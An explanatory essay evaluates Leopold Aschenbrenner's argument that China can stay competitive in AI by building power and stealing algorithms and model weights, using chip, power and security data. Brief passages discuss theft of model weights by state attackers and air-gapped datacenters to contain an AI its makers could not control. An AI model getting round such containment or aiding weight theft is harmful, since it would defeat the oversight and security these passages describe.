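# Aschenbrenner's argument that China can stay competitive in AI through power buildout and theft

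## What Aschenbrenner argued about China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher whom the AI company OpenAI had just fired, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. According to The Free Press, he meant it as a warning that AI was the biggest challenge to American national security since the atomic bomb. The essay forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people across most fields, by around 2027. AGI systems would then take over AI research and speed it up enormously. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion and expects it to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts.

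Aschenbrenner argued that China could catch up in AI once its government decided to try. He summed up how it could do this as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." Many people at the time thought China was out of the race, because the leading companies were American or British and US export controls limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Aschenbrenner granted that China was behind. Its best models matched only the second tier of American ones, and one of them, Yi-34B, seemed to copy the architecture of an openly released American model with a few lines of code changed.

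Aschenbrenner has since invested in his wider thesis through a hedge fund that shares the essay's name. The fund dates from 2024 and bets on growing AI capabilities and the infrastructure behind them. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) described its preference for electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners. The fund's assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion in July 2026, when a liquidity crisis forced it to sell its publicly traded shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. In November it managed a little more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, as Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported. In his latest letter to investors, he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor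 letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). He therefore stands to gain from the American construction boom that the essay calls for, although this doesn't make him wrong about China.

### Why the size of the lead matters

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided munitions and aircraft, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, compared with the coalition's 292 people and 31 tanks.

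He then argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, even a lead of months might be decisive. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the country that came second, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them.

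This argument depends almost entirely on superintelligence compressing military progress into a much shorter time. Someone who expects military technology to move at the pace of factories, field trials and procurement, even with superintelligent researchers, has much less reason to care whether China is two months or two years behind. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage doesn't require anything godlike.

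His second reason for wanting a long lead is safety. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI much smarter than people will do what they want. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to work on that problem, or devote a large share of its computing power to it. He expects that the US would race ahead regardless if its lead were only two months, for fear that China would get there first. He has little hope for a treaty, since either side could quickly break out of one and gain a great deal by doing so. He thinks the US should offer China a deal when it is clear that the US is going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

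### Older chips, at a higher price

By 2024 China had shown that it could manufacture chips on a 7nm process, about two generations behind the best of that year. Moving to a more advanced process would be hard without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Aschenbrenner argues that 7nm is enough. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had used a 7nm process for its A100, and OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. He adds that most of the gains in AI chips have come from better design.

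Aschenbrenner's test case is the Ascend 910B, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei. It cost about 120,000 yuan, or $17,000, and performed about as well as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's newer H100 was roughly three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Matching one H100 took three Ascends, which cost about $51,000, or 2 to 2.5 times as much. He rounds this to "2-3x worse" per dollar.

In a footnote, he also argues that more expensive chips would raise the cost of a whole datacenter less than one might think. Manufacturing a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), including its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges, and much of the rest is profit. GPUs in turn make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a datacenter. If a $100 billion datacenter contains $50 billion of GPUs, and manufacturing is 20% of their price, then making them costs $10 billion. If China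 had to spend three times as much on manufacturing, the datacenter would cost $120 billion, an increase of 20%.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the Chinese chip is as good as Nvidia's, and the Ascend wasn't. Aschenbrenner himself put it at two to three times worse per dollar. At that ratio, the $50 billion for GPUs becomes $100 billion to $150 billion, and a datacenter of equal performance costs $150 billion to $200 billion, not counting the extra power and networking that more chips need. That increase is much larger than 20%, but a determined state might still pay it, and his conclusion requires only that.

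Aschenbrenner is more cautious about quantity, calling it "a critical open question" how many 7nm chips China could produce. He notes that Huawei still relied on Western memory and that people disputed how many of the chips made by SMIC, its manufacturer, worked. But he argues that China could import its ordinary chips and use all its 7nm capacity for AI, and he sees "a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years.

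### Power as the limit

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, with its building and power supply, that a company uses to train one model. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold every two years. In *Situational Awareness*' chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extends that trend to 2030. He measures computing power in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one H100 chip) and electrical power in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

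| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | about $500 million | 0.01 GW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Running the 100 GW cluster in the last row all year would use 876 terawatt-hours of electricity, about a fifth of the roughly 4,250 that the whole United States generates. American generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Aschenbrenner writes that China had built about as much new generating capacity in the same decade as the US has in total, while American projects could spend ten years in environmental review and permitting. He concludes that China might outbuild the US on the largest clusters.

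Aschenbrenner calls power the tighter limit because chips looked easy to scale. AI chips took up probably less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and a buyer might wait a year for GPUs but much longer for a power plant. He observed this bottleneck in America, where companies can order from TSMC. It doesn't obviously carry over to Chinese companies that have to depend on SMIC, and their bottleneck might well be a different one. The 2030 cluster needs 100 million H100-equivalents, or 300 million chips of the Ascend 910B's quality at three to one H100. Better designs would lower that number. Still, Aschenbrenner reckons that the cluster would take about a year of TSMC's entire advanced output, and nothing in the essay shows that China could come near that.

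Weaker chips also reduce China's advantage in power. The table allows one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which already assumes some efficiency gains, since a real H100 needed about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. Aschenbrenner accepts that 7nm chips might do half as much work per watt as American chips. If so, China would need 200 GW to match an American cluster of 100 GW, and the first 100 GW of extra power it built would only offset its less efficient chips.

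### Stealing the methods, then the model

Aschenbrenner credits at least half of the progress in AI to algorithmic advances, the better methods that let a company train a better model with the same chips. He estimates that these methods raise the efficiency of computing power by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. A lead of two to four years in methods would therefore be equivalent to having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, which is the range he gives for the American advantage if American companies can keep their methods to themselves.

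Aschenbrenner had another reason to expect secrets to matter more. Until a year or two earlier, AI researchers had published nearly everything, and anyone with enough money could build a decent model. Then the leading companies stopped publishing. They were also running into what he calls the data wall, a shortage of fresh internet text to train on, and were looking for ways past it, such as having models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate. He thought these unpublished methods, or algorithmic secrets, would be the key to AGI and that a country without them would be stuck.

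Aschenbrenner estimates that the export controls on Nvidia's chips amount to "perhaps a 3x increase in compute cost" for Chinese companies, which is about the gain from one year of algorithmic progress. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he complains that the US was willing to cost its own investors hundreds of billions of dollars to impose that handicap while it let equally valuable secrets leak widely. He says that thousands of people at the AI companies knew the most important secrets, that the companies did almost no background checks, and that a rival could learn the essentials of a breakthrough in an hour's call. Unless security improved drastically, he expected key breakthroughs toward AGI to reach China within 12 to 24 months, which would end the American lead in methods.

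The fourth step is the theft of the model itself. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner didn't much mind if China stole GPT-4, because it would soon be out of date and wouldn't reveal how to build the next model. He most feared that, just before the intelligence explosion, China would steal the weights of a model good enough to do AI research on its own. China could immediately put copies of it to work and start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind. It might then go faster than the US if it took fewer precautions.

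On these figures, China could hardly catch up through construction alone. To match an American company with a tenfold lead in methods and a 10 GW cluster, it would need 100 GW, or more if its chips were less efficient. If China stole those methods, the two countries would have models of about the same quality, and the one with more computing power to run them could pull ahead. Aschenbrenner makes this point in reply to people who think America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked. He says that matching America's models might be all China needs, because it could build a 100 GW cluster much more easily.

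### What has to be true

Aschenbrenner's forecast describes what China could do "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", meaning that it comes to believe AGI is near and will decide national power, and mobilizes accordingly. In 2024 he thought this had not fully happened. He expected Beijing to be convinced by the same signs that would convince Washington: AI systems that automate the work of software engineers, soaring revenue, and companies worth $10 trillion. As a precedent for catching up, he cites Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. He concedes that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it feels threatened, but he wouldn't plan on either. Until Chinese intelligence agencies make AI their first priority, American companies only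 have to keep out ordinary industrial spies, which he thinks they could manage on their own, though they could not defend against an all-out effort without the government's help.

The four steps aren't equally important to the argument either. Aschenbrenner calls the failure to protect algorithmic secrets probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster of about $100 billion or less, which falls between 1 and 10 GW in his table. Even a 10 GW cluster running all year would use only about 2% of American electricity, a little less than Washington state uses. A country could supply that much without China's record of building power plants. The trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster would come later, for training and running superintelligence, or for AGI if AGI turns out to be harder than he expects. He also admits to a large uncertainty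 about whether companies can spread a training run over a hundred sites. If they can, they won't have to find all the power in one place.

Aschenbrenner thinks the US also has the means to build 100 GW. The Marcellus and Utica shale, the gas field around Pennsylvania, already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW continuously, or 250 GW in the most efficient type of plant. He estimates that supplying a 100 GW cluster with new gas would take about 1,200 more wells, which 40 rigs could finish in under a year. Generators and turbines would be harder to get, but he estimates that the plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth or less of the cost of the cluster, and take about two years to build. The barriers, which he calls "entirely self-made", were permitting, the regulation of utilities and transmission lines, and the climate commitments of the government and technology companies.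 By his account, China's advantage in power lasts only as long as Americans accept the delays these barriers cause.

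## His proposals for securing AI companies, and the objections

Aschenbrenner thinks leaks are China's best chance of staying competitive, so he wants American AI companies to guard their algorithmic secrets and their model weights. He thinks the secrets need protection now, because American researchers are already inventing the methods he expects to lead to AGI, and a secret that leaks now could still help China years later. He considers current weights less important, but expects that protecting an AGI's weights will take years of preparation. In Situational Awareness, he argues that it requires new hardware and a different kind of datacenter, which engineers will need several attempts to get right. He thought AGI might be three or four years away, so he wanted the work to start in 2024.

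A company that started improving its security too late would have to either finish its AGI with little hope of keeping it from China, or stop until its security caught up and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner also gives reasons for better security that don't involve China. Terrorists or a rogue state could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and a datacenter with no outside connections would help contain an AI that its makers could not control.

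Aschenbrenner's precedent for secrecy comes from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements that showed graphite would work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. The Germans had no American figure to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. This is about as favorable an example as he could have found, because Germany's error made the secret far more valuable. By running its own experiments, a Chinese AI company may discover a method soon after an American one does.

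### Trading firms first, then the government

In Aschenbrenner's first stage, which needs no help from the state, AI companies would copy how hedge funds and quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street protect their secrets. People in that business told him that they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. He guesses that only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details that make a given breakthrough work, although more need the general idea. The company could vet those people, separate them from other teams and watch them closely.

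He doesn't expect this to stop a government that has made AGI its first priority. China might then spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of people to get into American companies, and might even send special forces. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after a crash program by private companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10%. That is one person's judgment, but Aschenbrenner also argues that the government can investigate employees thoroughly and imprison people who leak, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) knows far more than any company about how states attack.

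In the second stage, datacenters would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Aschenbrenner would apply the same rules to inference clusters, the datacenters that run finished models, because they also hold the weights. He expects them to be larger than the training clusters, and companies would want to use them to run automated AI researchers during an intelligence explosion. Staff would need security clearances, would work in the sealed rooms that American officials use for classified material, and would have less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Inspectors would check where every piece of hardware came from, and the NSA would keep trying to break in. He would add chips that encrypt their data, but he warns against relying on them alone, since attackers regularly get around hardware encryption.

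### RAND's two scales

Aschenbrenner defers for the details to RAND, an American research organization whose 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five attackers in a scale for algorithmic insights, its term for the novel methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It draws on 20 experts and identifies 44 methods of attack.

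| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the 2026 scale adds for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Limits on which teams see sensitive research |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, a ban on personal devices for AI research |
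| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, two-person access, strict travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Insiders have much less money than the criminal groups in the same row, but they already have access. RAND claims little even for SL5, the top of its scale, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. The billions of dollars Aschenbrenner expects China to spend would pay for several of these operations at once.

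Insights are harder to contain than weights. From SL2 upward, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. It can't do that with an idea, which its researchers carry in their heads and put into code, documents and messages. A valuable idea can also be short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say someone could give away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The central defense is therefore to divide the research into compartments, so that few people know all of it.

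A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen insight, which can then improve every model the thief trains. Stealing methods therefore doesn't end China's chip shortage, although it lets China get more out of each chip. The RAND researchers don't tell companies which asset to put first, but they mention that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thought spies were likelier to go after the weights. Aschenbrenner would object strongly to that choice, at least for the years before AGI.

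### What security would cost

AI companies' main objection is that strict security would slow their research. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company in competition with the others but would be worth accepting for the country. America would keep 90% of its speed as a lead over China, but it would have no lead if all its secrets leaked, however fast its researchers worked. He adds that the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that tightening security gradually will hurt companies less than doing it all at once.

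Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, American companies would improve their methods 27-fold over three years at full speed and about 19-fold at 90% speed. That loss is small if the alternative is to give China everything. But the 10% slowdown is only an illustration, and the strictest rules could slow companies much more. At half speed the gain would be only about fivefold, and China would be narrowing the gap if its own researchers did better than that. The worst outcome would be for a company to accept the delay and still lose its secrets.

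Strict security would slow safety research too. Much of that work is testing the strongest available model, and it goes faster when many people have access and can run whatever experiments they like. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that America has time for safety, but researchers would spend some of the time gained through secrecy waiting for permission to run experiments.

It is also doubtful whether companies could reach SL5 in time. Some of the specialized hardware that RAND recommended didn't exist in 2024. AI companies also depend on a lot of free software, some of it written by individual volunteers. If they wrote their own instead, it would have fewer users to find its flaws. A sealed datacenter makes it hard to get a huge file of weights out, but a company still has to bring in large amounts of training data, which an enemy could tamper with.

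Staffing might be harder still. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) described background checks that can take months or years, and cited a count in which nearly half of the top AI researchers came originally from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that if the government sent engineers to rural North Dakota, they would leave for startups. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weights, replied that only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules, because most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to its best model's weights.

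Nevo's answer works well for weights but less well for algorithmic secrets, which worry Aschenbrenner more. The later RAND report, which Nevo co-wrote, predicts that security will conflict more with productivity when protecting insights, because protecting conversations and documents means restricting more of everyone's daily work. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, yet AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. Aschenbrenner says only a few dozen people need to know about each breakthrough, but that would make the restriction manageable only if the breakthroughs were fairly separate.

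Aschenbrenner's rules for inference clusters would also make it very hard for a company to offer its best models to the public, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody can connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that outsiders can't extract its weights.

The experts RAND consulted about securing model weights disagreed about how much protection would be enough. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But imperfect security still helps, because fewer groups can steal a company's models once it reaches SL3 or SL4. The states that could still steal them have their own reasons to keep them from terrorists.

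Another objection is that better security could encourage a race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing isn't a disaster. Secure weights give both governments more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing, so they have more reason to hurry. But a country that can keep its lead can use some of that time to work on safety, while one that expects theft within weeks gains little by slowing down. Secure weights might therefore bring more countries into the race and still make its last stage less reckless, though nobody has measured either effect.

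### The case against racing

Many of Aschenbrenner's critics accept that AI companies need better security but object to the race he wants that security to serve. Some fear that talk of a race will prompt China to join it. Beijing has often followed the West's lead, as when it imprisoned He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, after an outcry among Western ethicists. If American officials treat AI mainly as a weapon, Chinese officials may do the same, and then China's engineers and its ability to direct resources would become the threat that Aschenbrenner describes. These critics therefore want companies to improve their security quietly. They have most reason to worry if AGI is as close as he thinks, because without being prompted by talk of a race, China would have little time to begin a crash program.

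Talk of an AI race began before Aschenbrenner, which weakens this criticism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition while arguing against restrictions on American technology. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, and some of its officials later became convinced that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Many people in Washington already believed much of this when *Situational Awareness* was published, so China had plenty of other American statements to react to.

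Transformer also shows how the story of an AI race with China benefits the people who tell it. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used it to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. Biden's officials cited the race to justify keeping American chips from China, while some of Trump's have cited it to argue for selling them. This doesn't prove that the race is imaginary, since companies can also profit from a true story. But officials have good reason to seek evidence about China from sources other than companies that want contracts or fewer rules.

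Another criticism is that when governments treat a danger as a matter of national survival, they accept emergency measures, make decisions in secret, and listen less to people who urge restraint. In the 1940s, scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost to officials who wanted an American advantage. This tendency undermines Aschenbrenner's hope that America would use its lead to work on safety, because a government that believes it is in a close race won't pause, even if it is far ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb program had failed, and American leaders later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist.

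*Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay from autumn 2024, accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that winning a race to AGI helps America only if Americans can control what they build, which Aschenbrenner himself calls an unsolved problem. The essay also warns that China and Russia would probably attack first if they believed America was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's own views strengthen this warning, because he thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent and expects China to understand what is at stake. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent within months would have a strong motive to act before then. To avoid this, America would have to gain its advantage before its rivals noticed, which would be hard to do with clusters that use as much power as a large city.

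### Treaties and "joint guardrails"

Aschenbrenner responds to calls for cooperation by arguing that either side would gain too much by breaking a treaty and sprinting ahead. Each would know the other was tempted, so fear alone might push either to cheat.

Whether he is right depends largely on whether each side could catch the other in time. A country can't easily hide the construction of a 10 GW cluster, but the cluster's owner could later switch it from serving customers to automated AI research. That change would be hard to see from outside, so inspectors would probably have to go inside the datacenters. His security measures would make that harder, because a building designed to keep out Chinese spies would also keep out Chinese inspectors unless the two governments had planned for them.

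Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), who found little further detail in China's own record of the meeting. The only concrete point came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

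The two governments still differ on how far to go. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations. But the subject is no longer taboo in Beijing. Days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, although it didn't call for slowing down.

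These talks are evidence that rivalry doesn't rule out discussion. They don't yet test Aschenbrenner's claim about treaties, because they don't limit how either country trains or runs its models, and a government that raced ahead would not be breaking a commitment. An agreement to cap the largest training runs, with inspections, would test the claim.

The AI company Anthropic agrees with Aschenbrenner that a strong position would help, arguing that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would support efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a lead. The critics' worry also applies to its argument, because the steps that secure the lead may convince Beijing that America wants dominance.

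In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, Harjas (2026) uses Aschenbrenner's premise about theft to argue that America shouldn't let its AI companies push the frontier until they are secure. Harjas points out that security startups have broken into leading AI companies within hours, and infers that a government's hackers could easily steal the companies' secrets. If one of those companies builds a superhuman AI researcher before it can keep such hackers out, China may get it too, and America will no longer have a lead that gives it time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner foresaw in 2024 that America might have to choose between pausing and risking this kind of theft, and he wanted a crash effort on security so that it would never have to. A pause would do little harm to America's lead if China's progress depends on American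 secrets, because China would stall as well. But Chinese companies would use the time to catch up if they can advance through their own research.

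## Can China make up for scarce chips by building more power?

Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters to run short of power before chips, which would favor China. His critics reply that China already has more power than its chips can use. Both sides accept that China builds power plants faster than America does, but they disagree about how far electricity can make up for a shortage of chips.

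Building more power can only partly make up for scarce chips. A country with plenty of electricity can run inefficient chips, but if each chip also does less work, the country needs more of them. If a Chinese chip does a third as much work as an H100, and half as much per watt, China would need 300 million chips and 200 GW to match the 100 GW American cluster. New power plants can supply the 200 GW, but China would still need to obtain the 300 million chips.

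### China's lead in power

China's lead in building power has grown since 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote that it had built the equivalent of the whole US grid in a decade. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) said that China had now built that much in four years, including more than 540 GW in 2025 alone. American developers added 53 GW that year, their most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any, made up 15 GW of the American figure.

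China added power capacity more slowly in 2026. Its total capacity rose from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 (Porylo, *China Installed Power Capacity Up 16% Y/Y In 2025*, 2026) to 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026 (Xinhua, the state news agency, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). That is a gain of about 270 GW in ten months, compared with roughly 400 GW in the same months of 2025, based on the growth rates in the two reports. But 270 GW is still about three times the 86 GW that American developers planned for all of 2026.

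These totals make China look somewhat stronger than it is, because wind and solar made up more than 430 GW of its additions in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), and a training cluster needs power day and night. Grid planners count only the share of a plant's capacity that they can rely on when supplies are tight. For PJM, the largest American grid, that share is 13% for solar, 34% for onshore wind and 78% for gas, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

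In the year to October 2026, China added about 186 GW of solar, 118 GW of wind and just over 100 GW of everything else. At PJM's rates, that comes to well over 100 GW of dependable capacity. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the American gain, on a similar basis, at barely 15 GW a year. PJM's rates may not suit China's grid, but only a very large error in them would close the gap.

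China's grid is also much bigger. The country used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than twice as much as the US, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). But less efficient chips would use up most of that advantage. A 200 GW cluster would take about 17% of China's consumption, not much less than the fifth of American generation that a 100 GW cluster would take. China would still have the advantage of adding power quickly. Its consumption grew by about 500 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and three and a half years of such growth would run the 200 GW cluster if nothing else needed the electricity.

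Two retrospectives rate Aschenbrenner well on power. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude grade the essay's predictions, and it marked the one about Chinese power infrastructure as right. The capacity figures support that grade. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) also counts power as a success, but it grades a different claim, that power would limit construction in America. Aschenbrenner could be right about both and still be wrong that power is what limits China.

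### How American companies get their power

Aschenbrenner was right that American projects would get stuck. New datacenters in Northern Virginia, the world's largest datacenter market, faced waits of up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise power for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029. On the PJM grid, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements, mostly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

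Aschenbrenner was too optimistic in thinking that gas plants would take about two years to build. Buyers now wait three to four years for gas turbines and large transformers, up from about 18 months, so a new plant takes at least four years. The looser permitting rules he recommended wouldn't produce more turbines.

AI companies have found ways to get power without the grid. xAI, for example, rented gas generators that arrive by road for its Memphis datacenter and accepted much higher running costs. Others have bought fuel cells and smaller gas engines, which are easier to get than large turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say getting power this way proved far easier than many people had feared. Electricity is a small part of a datacenter's cost, so a company that already has the chips will pay a high price to switch them on sooner. Some companies also accept more interruptions. Many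 of Meta's new AI datacenters have no backup generators, and its Ohio campus will never connect to the PJM grid.

Most American datacenters still run on grid power, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply well over half of the new ones from 2028. Orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Taylor and Reolfi found in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026) that developers had canceled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants planned at the start of 2025. A shortage of turbines could still delay the rest. Politics could also slow the buildout. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, where developers are planning some of the largest sites, ordered an audit of datacenter projects before they connect to the state's grid.

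Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected American datacenters to grow by 21 GW in 2026. That is about twice the 10 GW at the upper end of what Aschenbrenner thinks an AGI cluster will need, though the growth is spread across many companies and sites. The 100 GW cluster looks much further off. Chan reports that the International Energy Agency expects all American datacenters together to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about half of what that one cluster would use. CSIS expects over 800 terawatt-hours, but even that would leave almost nothing for other datacenters.

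### Too few chips

Chan says China's main bottleneck in the near term is its capacity to make advanced chips. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the finest circuits call for extreme ultraviolet machines, which China can't buy. Chinese manufacturers, chiefly SMIC, have to print the same layer in several passes on older machines. Each pass can introduce errors, so fewer chips on each wafer work and each working chip costs more.

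Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to a third of an H100, those 1.25 million chips would equal about 420,000 H100s. Aschenbrenner's estimate for the whole world in 2024 was 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents. Running all 1.25 million chips would take about 0.8 GW, or 2.5 GW if each did as much work as an H100 but was half as efficient. China adds that much dependable capacity in about a week.

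Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. The table shows how long it would take to fill clusters of different sizes if every chip went to a single cluster.

| American cluster to match | Chinese chips needed | Power needed in China | Time at the 2026 rate | Time at five times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 3 million | 2 GW | 2.4 years | 6 months |
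| 10 GW | 30 million | 20 GW | 24 years | 5 years |
| 100 GW | 300 million | 200 GW | 240 years | 48 years |

The newest Huawei chip may well do more than a third of an H100's work, which would shorten these times. But even if every chip matched the H100, the largest cluster would take 80 years at the 2026 rate. China's power would give it an advantage at 100 GW, but it has far too few chips for a cluster of that size. It might get enough chips for a cluster of 1 GW, or eventually 10 GW, but American companies can power those too.

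Cheap electricity helps China use the chips it has. Huawei links hundreds of them into systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which offer strong performance but use more power than comparable American systems. Such systems would be less attractive to a company that paid more for electricity or had to wait years for it. But these systems still need more chips, which have to come from the same few factories.

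AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wondered why the US still let China buy this memory. Washington restricted those sales in December 2024. He had named memory and advanced packaging as the main near-term limits on making more GPUs, even for companies that could buy from anyone. Advanced packaging is the step that joins the memory to the processor. Chinese companies therefore can't get around the shortage just by making more processors.

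China's AI companies are also short of money. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Egypt Independent quoted Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, as saying that the performance gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening". Experts cited in the article blamed limited access to chips and capital.

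In its grades for Harris, Claude also marked Aschenbrenner right about 7nm chips. A commenter objected that China hadn't yet produced a capable chip at all. That goes too far, since Chinese chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. But the grade is generous too, because Aschenbrenner also thought that within a few years China might be able to "spend a bit more and get ample compute", even for trillion-dollar clusters. China's output in 2026 is far short of that.

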